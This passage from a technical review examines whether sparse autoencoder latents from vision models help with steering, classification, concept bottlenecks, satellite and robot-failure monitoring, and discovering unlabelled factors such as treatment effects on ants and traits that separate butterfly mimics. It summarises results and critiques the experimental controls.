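It is hard to tell from a changed prediction which visual property a latent controls. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) therefore edits a latent and uses a separate decoder to turn the edited patch tokens back into an image. The images that most activated one latent showed birds with pale tails, many of them in flight, so the latent could have represented tail colour, pose or flight. Increasing it turned the tail white without changing the pose.

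To test whether such images help, they gave a language model some evidence about a latent and two new photographs, and asked which photograph activated the latent more. The photographs in each pair had similar embeddings, and guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for DINOv3:

| Evidence about the latent | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of its top images | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
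| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All of those images and the edited ones | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Edited images helped a little on birds and cars and hurt slightly on ImageNet. Ordinary photographs with low activation helped much more and are very easy to collect. The first row matters most for anyone who relies on labels, because a description written from a latent's top images was only 12 or 13 percentage points better than guessing on these deliberately difficult pairs of birds and cars.

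Gu and colleagues also combined the two kinds of test by feeding the edited image back into the vision model. If a latent represents what the edit appears to change, increasing it should produce an image that activates it more. The activation moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time for single patch latents and 87.0% of the time for class-token latents, which they edited indirectly through groups of patch latents. Some of the failures may come from the image decoder, because an edited activation can be unlike any it was trained on.

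## Latents as inputs to classifiers and other predictors

An SAE computes its latents from a vision model's activation and nothing else, so they can't contain anything about the image that the activation lacks. Let $x$ be the activation, $z$ the latents and $Y$ a label, such as a bird's species. The data processing inequality of information theory then gives

$$I(Y; z) \le I(Y; x)$$

where $I(Y; x) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid x)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. The two sides are equal only if the latents keep everything in the activation that bears on the label. Giving a classifier both the activation and the latents doesn't get around the limit, because the best classifier that sees both is no better than the best one that sees only the activation.

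SAE reconstructions probably do lose some information in practice. Kubaty and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, then tested it on SAE reconstructions of those embeddings. They switched off weak latents until the reconstructions reached a chosen error. As that error (NMSE) rose from 0.25 to 0.35, the classification loss for a BatchTopK SAE rose from 1.9 to 3.3. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 6.9. CEDAR, their rotation of the embedding's own axes, did almost as well as the SAE at every error level. The test may overstate how much information is lost, since the classifier wasn't trained on reconstructions and might have done better if it had been.

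### What latents can still add

The inequality applies to the best possible classifier. A real classifier has a limited form, usually linear, and is trained on a limited number of labelled examples, so it may do better with latents even if the latents contain slightly less information.

One possible gain comes from the SAE's non-linear step. In the example with three factors in two dimensions, suppose the task is to tell a blank image from an image with exactly one factor. The single-factor images lie at the corners of a triangle, (1, 0), (-0.5, 0.87) and (-0.5, -0.87), and the blank image lies at the average of the corners, (0, 0). A linear classifier gives each image the score $w \cdot x + b$, so the blank image's score is the average of the three corner scores. If those are all positive, the blank image's score is positive too, so no straight line can separate it from the others.

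An SAE with the right directions gives the blank image the code (0, 0, 0) and the other three images (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rule "latents sum to more than 0.4" then classifies all four correctly. The ReLU makes this possible, because without it the three scores would add up to zero for every image. No classifier, whether or not it uses latents, can distinguish an image with all three factors from the blank one, because the two have the same activation.

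However, the rule works without the right directions. If we replace the three learned directions with many random directions $u$ of length one, the average of $\max(0, x \cdot u)$ is the length of $x$ divided by $\pi$. This average is about 0.32 for each single-factor image and zero for the blank one, so a threshold of 0.1 separates them just as well.

Latents could also make it easier to learn from few labels. In 2004 Andrew Ng showed that logistic regression with an L1 penalty on its weights needs a number of labelled examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. With an L2 penalty, rotating the coordinates doesn't change the predictions, and Ng proved that any method with this property can need a number of examples that grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant features.

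An L1 penalty helps little on a dense embedding, where a factor such as stripes is typically spread over most of the coordinates. If an SAE gives stripes their own latent, the classifier only has to select that one, and the 16,383 irrelevant latents do little harm. This argument holds only if the label depends on a few latents. If the SAE has split "dog" into a hundred breeds, a dog classifier has to select a hundred latents and needs examples of most of the breeds.

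The last possible gain is a classifier that a person can read. A linear probe on a dense embedding has about a thousand weights per class, none of which means much alone. A probe on latents can use a short list of named features, such as "webbed feet" and "long beak", and a person can remove a background feature such as "water" from the list. This advantage remains even if accuracy falls a little, but it depends on the latents being named correctly.

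### Latents against embeddings on ImageNet

Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either the class-token embedding or the latents of an SAE with eight times as many entries. They tested the classifiers on four other datasets that show the same kinds of object but look different. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs, ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 pencil sketches, ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs selected because they fool classifiers, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

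| Encoder and input | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, embedding | 83.23 | 75.00 | 62.18 | 58.19 | 75.15 |
| DINOv2, latents | 83.84 | 75.46 | 63.38 | 61.83 | 66.31 |
| CLIP, embedding | 79.67 | 70.16 | 53.50 | 42.07 | 57.54 |
| CLIP, latents | 81.85 | 72.54 | 53.83 | 39.56 | 55.77 |
| ResNet, embedding | 80.14 | 68.61 | 28.75 | 5.00 | 27.34 |
| ResNet, latents | 78.28 | 66.38 | 25.37 | 2.61 | 23.21 |

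Latents gave higher accuracy than the embeddings in seven of the fifteen comparisons: four with DINOv2, three with CLIP and none with the ResNet. Averaged over the four shifted collections, latents lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for the ResNet. The table therefore doesn't support, as a general claim, Olson and colleagues' conclusion that latents generalise better to shifted data than the embeddings do.

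The DINOv2 average includes two large changes in opposite directions. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on ImageNet-A, or about 270 images, and fell by 8.8 points on ImageNet-R, or about 2,650 images. Accuracy also rose on pencil sketches, even though the SAE had trained only on ImageNet's photographs. This is evidence against an obvious explanation for the fall on ImageNet-R, that the SAE's training had left it without good latents for paintings and cartoons.

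Olson and colleagues attribute the ResNet's drops in performance to its embedding, which they consider less general because the network was trained only on ImageNet. They also suspect that training the SAE on ImageNet makes ImageNet's classes easier to fit. That would explain why DINOv2 and CLIP improved on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, the dataset most similar to it.

### What a fair comparison requires

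Using the same training settings for every classifier doesn't tune them equally well, because a learning rate that suits 12,000 sparse latents may suit 1,500 dense coordinates badly. Olson and colleagues trained SAEs with seven levels of sparsity, three dictionary sizes and three architectures, but didn't tune the classifiers on the embeddings. They acknowledge that extensive tuning might have raised these baselines' scores, and say they lacked the computing power to try it. A gain of 0.6 points on ImageNet could easily disappear after such tuning.

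The classifiers should also be of similar size. With 1,000 classes, a linear classifier on DINOv2's embedding has about 1.5 million weights, while one on the latents has about 12.3 million. Researchers can give the baseline a hidden layer as wide as the SAE's dictionary, or limit the classifier on latents to as many non-zero weights as the baseline has.

A comparison also needs a control with random directions, because a wide layer of random ReLU units can make classes easier to separate, as the triangle example shows. Only improvement over this control is evidence that the SAE has learned useful directions.

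As a related check, Olson and colleagues trained SAEs without a sparsity penalty and found results similar to those of the original embeddings. These SAEs presumably gave the classifier as many weights as the sparse ones did, so this is decent evidence that size alone doesn't explain the gains. But the check doesn't replace the random control, because an SAE trained without the penalty can learn latents that are nearly always active, and a latent that is always active is a linear function of the activation. Removing the penalty may therefore have removed the useful non-linearity along with the sparsity.

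### Classifiers built on named latents

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a list of concepts that people can understand, then classifies it from those scores alone, usually with a linear layer. Early versions needed a person or a language model to write the list, which could include concepts that the vision model couldn't detect. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) used SAE latents as the list. They trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of captioned web images, without reference to any classification task. They then named each latent with whichever of 20,000 common English words had the CLIP text vector closest to the latent's decoder direction.

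The names were often good but depended on the vocabulary. Two latents for different kinds of bridge were both named "bridge", and when Rao and colleagues removed that word from the vocabulary, the nearest remaining names included "prague" and "lisbon".

With CLIP ViT-B/16, classifiers on these latents came within one percentage point of a linear probe on four datasets, including ImageNet (79.5% against 80.2%). They were also more accurate than the earlier bottleneck models in the comparison. Unlike Olson and colleagues' CLIP latents, these latents didn't outperform the embedding on ImageNet. This may be because the SAE was trained on other images, or because the 80.2% came from previously published work, where the probe may have been tuned more carefully.

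Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on a version of Waterbirds whose training images always show land birds on land and water birds on water. The classifier used only five latents per class, and they then deleted the latents unrelated to birds.

| Test images | Before deletion | Only bird-related latents | Only the other latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
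| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

Keeping only the bird-related latents lowered accuracy by less than two points on the two groups that match the training images. Changing any single coordinate of a dense embedding probably would not do this, so the readable classifier had an advantage here. But the edit requires someone to know that the background is misleading and to recognise the latents that represent it.

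High accuracy doesn't show that a concept bottleneck uses its concepts as their names suggest. The concept scores are continuous, so a few hundred of them can encode most of an embedding. Earlier researchers found that a dense linear classifier on these scores can match the original model even if the concepts are random words, once there are about half as many concepts as embedding dimensions. Researchers call this information leakage. SAEs usually have many more latents than that, so nearly matching a linear probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the latents are meaningful.

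To limit leakage, De Santis, Tong and colleagues compare classifiers that use the same small number of concepts per decision (*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, 2026). They multiply each concept's score by its weight for a class, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. For example, if the products are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two make up 90% of the total and the first three 96%, so the count is three. The number of contributing concepts is the average of this count over images and classes.

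Rao and colleagues' method did much worse with an average of five contributing concepts than its earlier results suggested. De Santis and colleagues propose a new method, M-CBM.

| Method, with five contributing concepts | 200 bird species | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 35.4% | 46.7% |
| Rao and colleagues, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
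| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| M-CBM's backbone, without a bottleneck | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The drop for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, from 79.5% to 60.2%, suggests that most of the accuracy came from many small contributions that nobody would read. However, M-CBM's lead is partly due to its backbones, which were already trained to recognise these birds, lesions or ImageNet classes, whereas CLIP is a general encoder.

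M-CBM also doesn't use latents as inputs. De Santis and colleagues train an SAE on the backbone's activations and ask GPT-4.1 to name each latent from ten images that activate it and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present, for about $0.14 per concept. A new layer learns to predict those labels from the original embedding, and the final classifier uses that layer's outputs. De Santis and colleagues chose this route because a latent's name is only a hypothesis about what it detects. They treat the SAE as good for proposing concepts and ordinary supervised training as better for detecting them. This fits Klotz and colleagues' finding that linear probes matched bird attributes much better than small groups of latents did.

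Even M-CBM didn't eliminate leakage. On the bird images, real concepts gave more accurate predictions than random words when three to five concepts contributed to each decision, but accuracy was about equal with ten or more.

Other work keeps the general approach but names the latents differently. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also starts from an SAE on CLIP. A multimodal model then describes the images that most activate each latent, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines the bottleneck and the SAE in one model.

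### Satellite embeddings

SAEs are a natural fit for satellite embeddings, because scientists often train a predictor on labels from one region and apply it to the whole world. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on two public sets of embeddings, AlphaEarth and Tessera, which represent each ten-metre pixel of the Earth's land surface with 64 and 128 numbers respectively. The main SAEs had 1,024 latents, with an average of 16 active per pixel.

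Individual latents were worse detectors of a single kind of land cover than the embedding's own coordinates. Benson and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random pixel of the right kind above a random pixel of another kind, where guessing gives 0.5. For each kind of land cover, they selected the most specific latent and the most specific coordinate that detected it. The coordinates had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the latents. However, each selected latent detected only its own kind of land cover, while the selected coordinates typically detected eight of the 20 kinds.

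Sparsity largely explains both results. A latent that is zero on most pixels can reach an AUROC of 0.65 only if it is active on at least 30% of the pixels of a given kind, and the average latent is active on 1.6% of all pixels. SAEs with a random, frozen decoder were just as specific. Training did improve reconstruction, and on AlphaEarth it reduced the unexplained variation from 22% to 2.7%.

Benson and colleagues also tested whether latents can be used to detect unreliable predictions. They trained a linear model to predict tree canopy height and applied it to places increasingly unlike its training data. For each new pixel, they measured the distance to the five nearest training pixels, weighting features by importance. They checked how well this distance ranked the model's errors across 88 test regions.

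Distances between BatchTopK codes ranked the errors better than distances between embeddings in 77 of the 88 regions for AlphaEarth and 75 for Tessera, with median gains in rank correlation of 0.17 and 0.21. A random sparse code of the same size and sparsity achieved the whole gain on AlphaEarth and about a third of it on Tessera. Without this control, Benson and colleagues would probably have mistakenly attributed the AlphaEarth gain to the learned dictionary. When the target was elevation instead of canopy height, latents did no better than the embedding in about half of the regions. Benson and colleagues conclude that the method isn't ready for practical use.

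### Detecting when a robot is failing

Vision-language-action policies are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of three such policies and built a failure alarm from the latents. They first fixed a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They named a latent after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the latent was active, and they tested the names again on attempts they had not used to choose them.

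The alarm uses five numbers for each named latent: whether it is active now, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switches on or off. A logistic model combines them into a failure score. The baseline was a similar monitor that used the full activation and its running averages. Each cell gives the AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones, followed in brackets by the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm.

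| Policy and task | Full activation | Named latents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulation | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, pot on stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
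| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

The two monitors detected failures about equally well, except on the bell task, where the one with latents did better. For $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, the monitor with latents also raised the alarm sooner, a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. On the real robot, neither of the monitors in the table was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, in which the operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong.

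A tie is a good result for the latents if their names help explain the alarm. Because the score is a weighted sum, one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to an alarm. In one failure, the latent for "gripper closing next" was active while the latent for "gripper near the bowl" was not, which suggests that the policy closed the gripper too early. But a language model that wrote diagnoses from these records identified the failure type correctly in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the list of concepts, because a simple rule applied to the same records did about as well.

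Names given to random directions did not hold up on new attempts, which is good evidence that the SAEs learned something meaningful. The detection results don't appear to include a random control, so they can't show that detection needs a trained dictionary.

### Negative results from language models

The most careful tests of latents as inputs come from language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses 113 binary classification tasks and focuses on conditions in which latents ought to help: few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained an L1-penalized logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the full activation, each tuned over ten settings.

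One study tested whether adding latents helps someone who already has the baselines. For each task, it selected the method with the best validation score and recorded that method's test score. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected latents on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

Adding latents brought no meaningful average improvement at any training-set size from 2 to 1,024 examples or at any level of class imbalance, although Ng's argument implies that they should help most clearly when labels are scarce. In direct comparisons with wrong labels or shifted test data, latents did no better overall than logistic regression. These results count against the argument's practical value but don't refute Ng's theorem, which assumes that a few features determine the label.

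A latent can seem to detect a concept but generalise badly. In one case, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how much an apparent advantage for latents can depend on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage after taking each latent's highest value across a whole passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, latents beat baselines that used only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that could also use the whole passage.

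Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025. They tested whether classifiers could recognise requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised by methods not seen in training. A linear probe on the activation had an AUROC above 0.999 even on these. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it well but did clearly worse on the new disguises. Further SAE training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

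Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded useful information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar data, but 0.048 lower for the new disguises. A low reconstruction error on ImageNet may likewise be weak evidence that latents will work well on unfamiliar images.

Some researchers expected sparse probes to ignore misleading cues, but later recognised that an SAE can represent a misleading cue as well as the real one. In Waterbirds, for instance, a sparse classifier may rely on a latent for water rather than one for beaks if both predict the training labels. Rao and colleagues' classifier improved because people removed the background latents.

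Readable latents did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless examples responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which presumably improved the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text more often ended with a full stop. They then showed that the flaw could be found without an SAE, by running an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it scored highest on punctuation.

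## Latents as a way to find factors that nobody labelled

Probes beat latents in most of the tests above, but someone first had to choose the factor each probe would detect. A biologist who wants to know what distinguishes two nearly identical butterflies in photographs cannot train a probe for a trait that nobody has named.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference explains why SAEs have done badly in some studies and well in others. In the studies with negative results, researchers chose the concept beforehand, for example when they asked whether a text mentioned a basketball player or told a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. The studies with positive results asked open questions, such as what makes people click on a headline, and used the SAE to supply concepts as candidate answers.

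"Unknown" here means the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, an editor may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

A probe trained on the outcome itself, such as the number of clicks, would probably predict well, but it is a single direction that combines every relevant factor. The inputs that score highest on it can reveal the strongest factor, as when Kantamneni and colleagues found that their probe for AI-written text responded to punctuation. Weaker factors are harder to see this way. An SAE provides thousands of separate candidates, and one can test each against the outcome.

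HypotheSAEs, which Rajiv Movva and colleagues published in 2025, trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the latents that predict an outcome, and has a language model describe each one. Peng, Movva and colleagues, some of whom developed the method, report that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model, or selecting coordinates of the embedding directly. Raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. A similar analysis of chatbot answers used latents to find that people often preferred toxic ones.

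### What a later check can catch

An unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it to find factors than when they use it as a classifier. If they see from a latent that surprise might attract clicks, they can label headlines for surprise and test the claim without the SAE. Even if the latent misses a third of surprising headlines, the labels will include them.

The check works only on hypotheses drawn from the SAE. If no latent represents a factor, or if its latent is too muddled for anyone to name, no later step will reveal the omission. SAEs recover rare factors least reliably, and those are often the ones that nobody has labelled.

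A mixed latent can also make evidence inconclusive. Peng, Movva and colleagues give the example of a language model writing a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit". A "rabbit" latent was active as soon as the model had finished the first line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. A latent for animals in general would not have shown whether the model had planned the rhyme.

The paper's original 2025 title ended with "Not to Act on Known Concepts". Peng, Movva and colleagues dropped those words from the version they presented at ICML in 2026, where they allow that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts. The change seems wise, since the paper's evidence comes from a few examples, mostly in text, and the positive and negative studies differ in other ways besides whether the concept was known.

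Discovery is also a more modest aim than the original one. In an exchange that Sam Marks copied to the forum LessWrong, a researcher who had tested SAEs recalled that the early hopes were to find unknown concepts, represent them crisply, and ideally break down everything the model represents. The researcher thought that finding unknown concepts was still promising, but a weaker claim on its own. Marks disagreed that probing experiments test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply.

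### What did the treatment change?

A randomised trial is a natural place to look for unknown factors in images. Suppose ecologists expose randomly chosen ants to a substance and film them to see how it changes their behaviour. Normally they would choose a behaviour, label it in the videos and compare the exposed ants with the rest. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, instead compare the two groups on every SAE latent and ask experts to interpret the latents that differ. Because the exposed ants were chosen at random, a real difference between the groups is an effect of the substance.

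This would be simple if each affected factor had one latent and no other latent responded to it. To describe how far an SAE falls short, let $Z$ be its code of $m$ latents, and let $Y_1, \dots, Y_r$ be the factors that the treatment affects, each either present or absent. The effect of factor $k$ on the code is

$$v_k = \text{average of } Z \text{ with } Y_k \text{ set to present} \;-\; \text{average of } Z \text{ with } Y_k \text{ set to absent}$$

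"Set" means that someone changes the factor directly and leaves its usual causes alone, as in the image edits described earlier. For a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$, the leakage set contains every latent that responds to at least one affected factor, and the leakage index is its share of the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon = \bigcup_{k=1}^{r} \{\, j : |(v_k)_j| \ge \varepsilon \,\}, \qquad \rho_\varepsilon = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon|}{m}$$

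If the substance affects only grooming and the SAE has 1,000 latents, the ideal index is 0.001. If 50 latents respond to grooming, the index is 0.05.

Mencattini and colleagues read a high index as a sign that latents respond to several factors. The index can also be high because the SAE has split or duplicated a concept. Fifty latents that each detect only grooming would give the same index as one grooming latent and 49 slightly contaminated ones.

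### Why larger trials flag more latents

Suppose the treatment raises the share of images with grooming from 40% to 60%. A latent for antennae averages half a standard deviation higher when ants groom, because grooming ants often clean their antennae. The treatment therefore raises this latent by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ standard deviations, although it has no separate effect on antennae.

To test latent $j$, one divides the difference between the group averages by its standard error. With $n$ images split equally between the groups, a true difference of $\tau_j$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_j$, the standard error is $2\sigma_j/\sqrt{n}$. For large $n$, the test statistic is approximately normal with a standard deviation of one and an average of

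$$\lambda_j = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\tau_j}{2\sigma_j}$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of latents, which keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%. With 1,000 latents, the statistic must exceed about 4.06 in absolute value. This threshold does not depend on the number of images $n$, while $\lambda_j$ grows with $\sqrt{n}$ for every latent with a non-zero effect. The chance of missing any particular one of these latents therefore falls to zero as $n$ grows. The chance of missing at least one also falls to zero, because it is no greater than the sum of the individual chances.

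For the antenna latent, $\lambda_j = 0.05\sqrt{n}$, which reaches the threshold of 4.06 at about 6,600 images. The statistic is then equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, so the test flags the latent half the time. With 13,000 images, it does so 95% of the time. A larger dictionary makes the correction stricter but gives little protection. With 16,384 latents, the test still flags this latent half the time at only about 8,700 images.

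Mencattini and colleagues call this the paradox of exploratory causal inference, because more data makes the result harder to interpret. They prove that a stronger treatment also makes it harder to interpret at a fixed sample size. Corrections for multiple testing don't help, because they limit false positives among latents that the treatment doesn't affect, and the treatment does change the antenna latent. The mistake is interpreting that change as an effect on antennae.

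### How Neural Effect Search works

The remedy that Mencattini and colleagues propose, Neural Effect Search, selects one latent at a time:

1. Test every latent for a difference between the groups, with a Bonferroni correction.
2. If none passes, stop. Otherwise, select the passing latent with the largest difference.
3. Test the remaining latents again, this time comparing only images on which the selected latents have similar values.
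4. Repeat from step 2.

In step 3, the method groups the images by whether each selected latent is above or below its median. It compares treated with untreated images within each group, then averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Before comparing, it subtracts the part of each remaining latent that varies with the selected ones, which makes the comparison more precise.

In the ant example, the search should select the grooming latent first. The antenna latent has the same average in both groups among images with grooming, and also among images without grooming, so the difference of 0.1 disappears and the search does not select it.

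That works if the grooming latent is a perfect detector. If it is instead active on 80% of images with grooming and 10% of images without, then among the images where it is inactive, 25% in the treated group and 13% in the untreated group still show grooming. About 0.06 of the antenna latent's difference of 0.1 remains after the adjustment, so a trial of roughly 18,000 images would still flag that latent half the time.

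Comparing only images that share a behaviour affected by the treatment can also reveal group differences that the treatment did not cause. For example, untreated ants that groom may be natural groomers, while treated ants may groom because of the substance. Among grooming ants, a latent that tracks temperament could then differ between the groups even though the treatment has no effect on temperament.

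Mencattini and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the search finds exactly one latent for each affected factor and then stops. The proof avoids both of these problems by assuming that the selected latents fully account for the factors they represent and that the second kind of bias is small and eventually vanishes. It also assumes that a factor's own latent always shows the largest remaining difference, but a mixed latent can violate this assumption. For example, if a treatment raises the frequency of two factors by 20 percentage points each, a pure latent of strength one changes by 0.2. A latent that responds to both factors with strength 0.6 changes by 0.24, so the search selects it first.

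Exact duplicates cause less trouble, because selecting one also removes the difference in the other. But latents that represent the same thing on different images can still both appear in the list.

### Hats, glasses and ants

Mencattini and colleagues first simulated trials with photographs of celebrities from CelebA. They assigned an imaginary treatment by coin flip, and the treatment changed the probability of wearing a hat and of wearing glasses. They represented each simulated person with a real photograph that had the matching attributes. The SAE had 9,216 latents and used activations from SigLIP. A method was correct if it returned only the latent that best detected hats (F1 of 0.84) and the one that best detected glasses (0.75).

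The trials had 30 to 1,000 images and effects of 10 to 80 percentage points. As the trials or the effects grew, every method found both latents. Ordinary tests also flagged so many other latents that their precision fell sharply, with or without a correction, while Neural Effect Search kept its precision high. Even when each method had to return exactly two latents, the ordinary tests did not exceed 0.5 for precision or recall, because they found the latent with the stronger effect and then one contaminated by it. Neural Effect Search usually found the two correct latents. When the treatment had no effect, it returned no latents.

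This is good evidence that selecting latents one at a time helps. The evidence is weaker for very slight leaks, which were too small to matter in trials of this size. With 9,216 latents and 1,000 images, a latent must differ between the groups by about 0.29 standard deviations for the corrected test to flag it half the time. The scoring is also strict, since a second latent that detected hats almost as well would count as an error, even though a scientist would interpret it correctly.

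The real trial, ISTAnt, has 44 videos of ants filmed in groups of three. Biologists had already labelled the videos by hand and found that the treatment affects grooming. Mencattini and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,608 latents on DINOv2 activations from the video frames, without using those labels. They ran the search without the Bonferroni correction because the sample was so small, and it returned two latents.

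The first latent was the best grooming detector of all 4,608, and a latent chosen at random would have a 1 in 4,608 chance of ranking first. This result is much better evidence than the significance test, because about 230 latents would be expected to pass at an uncorrected 5% level even if the treatment did nothing. Given that number, it is surprising that the search stopped after two.

The second latent responded to a black mark on the background, which appeared in the first four batches of videos and happened to coincide with the treatment. The substance can't have caused the mark, but an ecologist would want to know about the imbalance, and nobody would have thought to train a probe for the mark.

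The grooming latent has an F1 score of only 0.40, so Mencattini and colleagues advise against using it to measure the size of the effect. They recommend the method as "a rescue system for hypotheses they may have missed", followed by proper labelling.

### Telling butterfly mimics apart

Scientists had also looked for unnamed factors in observational images. In 2024 Konstantin Donhauser and colleagues used dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes SAEs, to extract biological concepts from a foundation model for microscopy. Beattie and colleagues studied photographs of *Heliconius* butterflies. Two species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved to look almost identical wherever they live together, and biologists have spent decades finding small differences between them.

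They trained Matryoshka TopK SAEs on DINOv3 activations from 24,800 *Heliconius* images. For each latent, they took its highest activation anywhere in an image, then measured how well this number separated the two mimics:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of each mimic. The Mann-Whitney statistic $U$ counts the pairs of images, one of each mimic, in which the first mimic's image has the higher activation. If a latent's values are 5, 4 and 1 for the first mimic and 3, 2 and 0 for the second, the first is higher in seven of the nine pairs, and selectivity is $2 \times |0.78 - 0.5| = 0.56$. Selectivity ranges from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. The calculation needs subspecies labels but no annotation of which part of the wing matters.

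A co-author who specialises in *Heliconius* wing patterns examined the five highest-ranked latents for each of three pairs.

| *H. erato* / *H. melpomene* subspecies | Known trait ranked first | Top five that match a known trait | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cyrbia* / *cythera* | fringe of the hindwing | 3 | two too diffuse to interpret |
| *lativitta* / *malleti* | black bar or stripes on the hindwing | 5 | none |
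| *notabilis* / *plesseni* | position of the red forewing patch | 4 | white patch on the upper forewing |

The top-ranked latent matched a known diagnostic trait in all three pairs, as did 60 to 100% of the top five latents. The method looks practical because an expert would need to check only a handful of latents out of thousands.

The 12 matches cover only three traits. The rankings pool latents from several SAEs, so all the matches within each pair are repeats of the same trait. This repetition across SAEs is mildly reassuring about a latent's stability, but the copies fill the top of the list and could hide a second, subtler trait.

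The experiment also does not compare the SAE with simpler methods. Ranking DINOv3's own coordinates, principal components or random directions by selectivity would show how much the SAE contributes. There is also no significance test for selectivity. If there were only 20 images of each mimic, the best of 16,384 irrelevant latents could reach a selectivity of about 0.7 by chance, compared with only about 0.2 if there were 200 of each.

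All three traits were already known, and Beattie and colleagues say they tested rediscovery and leave new discoveries to future work. They could check answers only for known traits, so a real discovery would count as a miss. For example, the white patch on *H. erato notabilis* counted as a miss because no diagnostic trait is well documented there. Someone would have to measure that patch on other specimens to learn whether it distinguishes the mimics. The search did reveal that one butterfly labelled *H. melpomene* was actually *H. erato*.

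Outside vision, researchers have gone further. Beattie and colleagues cite 2026 work in which the company Goodfire used a model of epigenetic data and, according to the work's title, found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

### Describing traits in insect images

Museums hold billions of specimens, and measuring their traits by hand takes minutes per specimen. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE latents to decide which parts of a specimen a language model should describe. The SAE has 24,576 latents and uses DINOv2 activations from BIOSCAN-5M images of insects and other arthropods.

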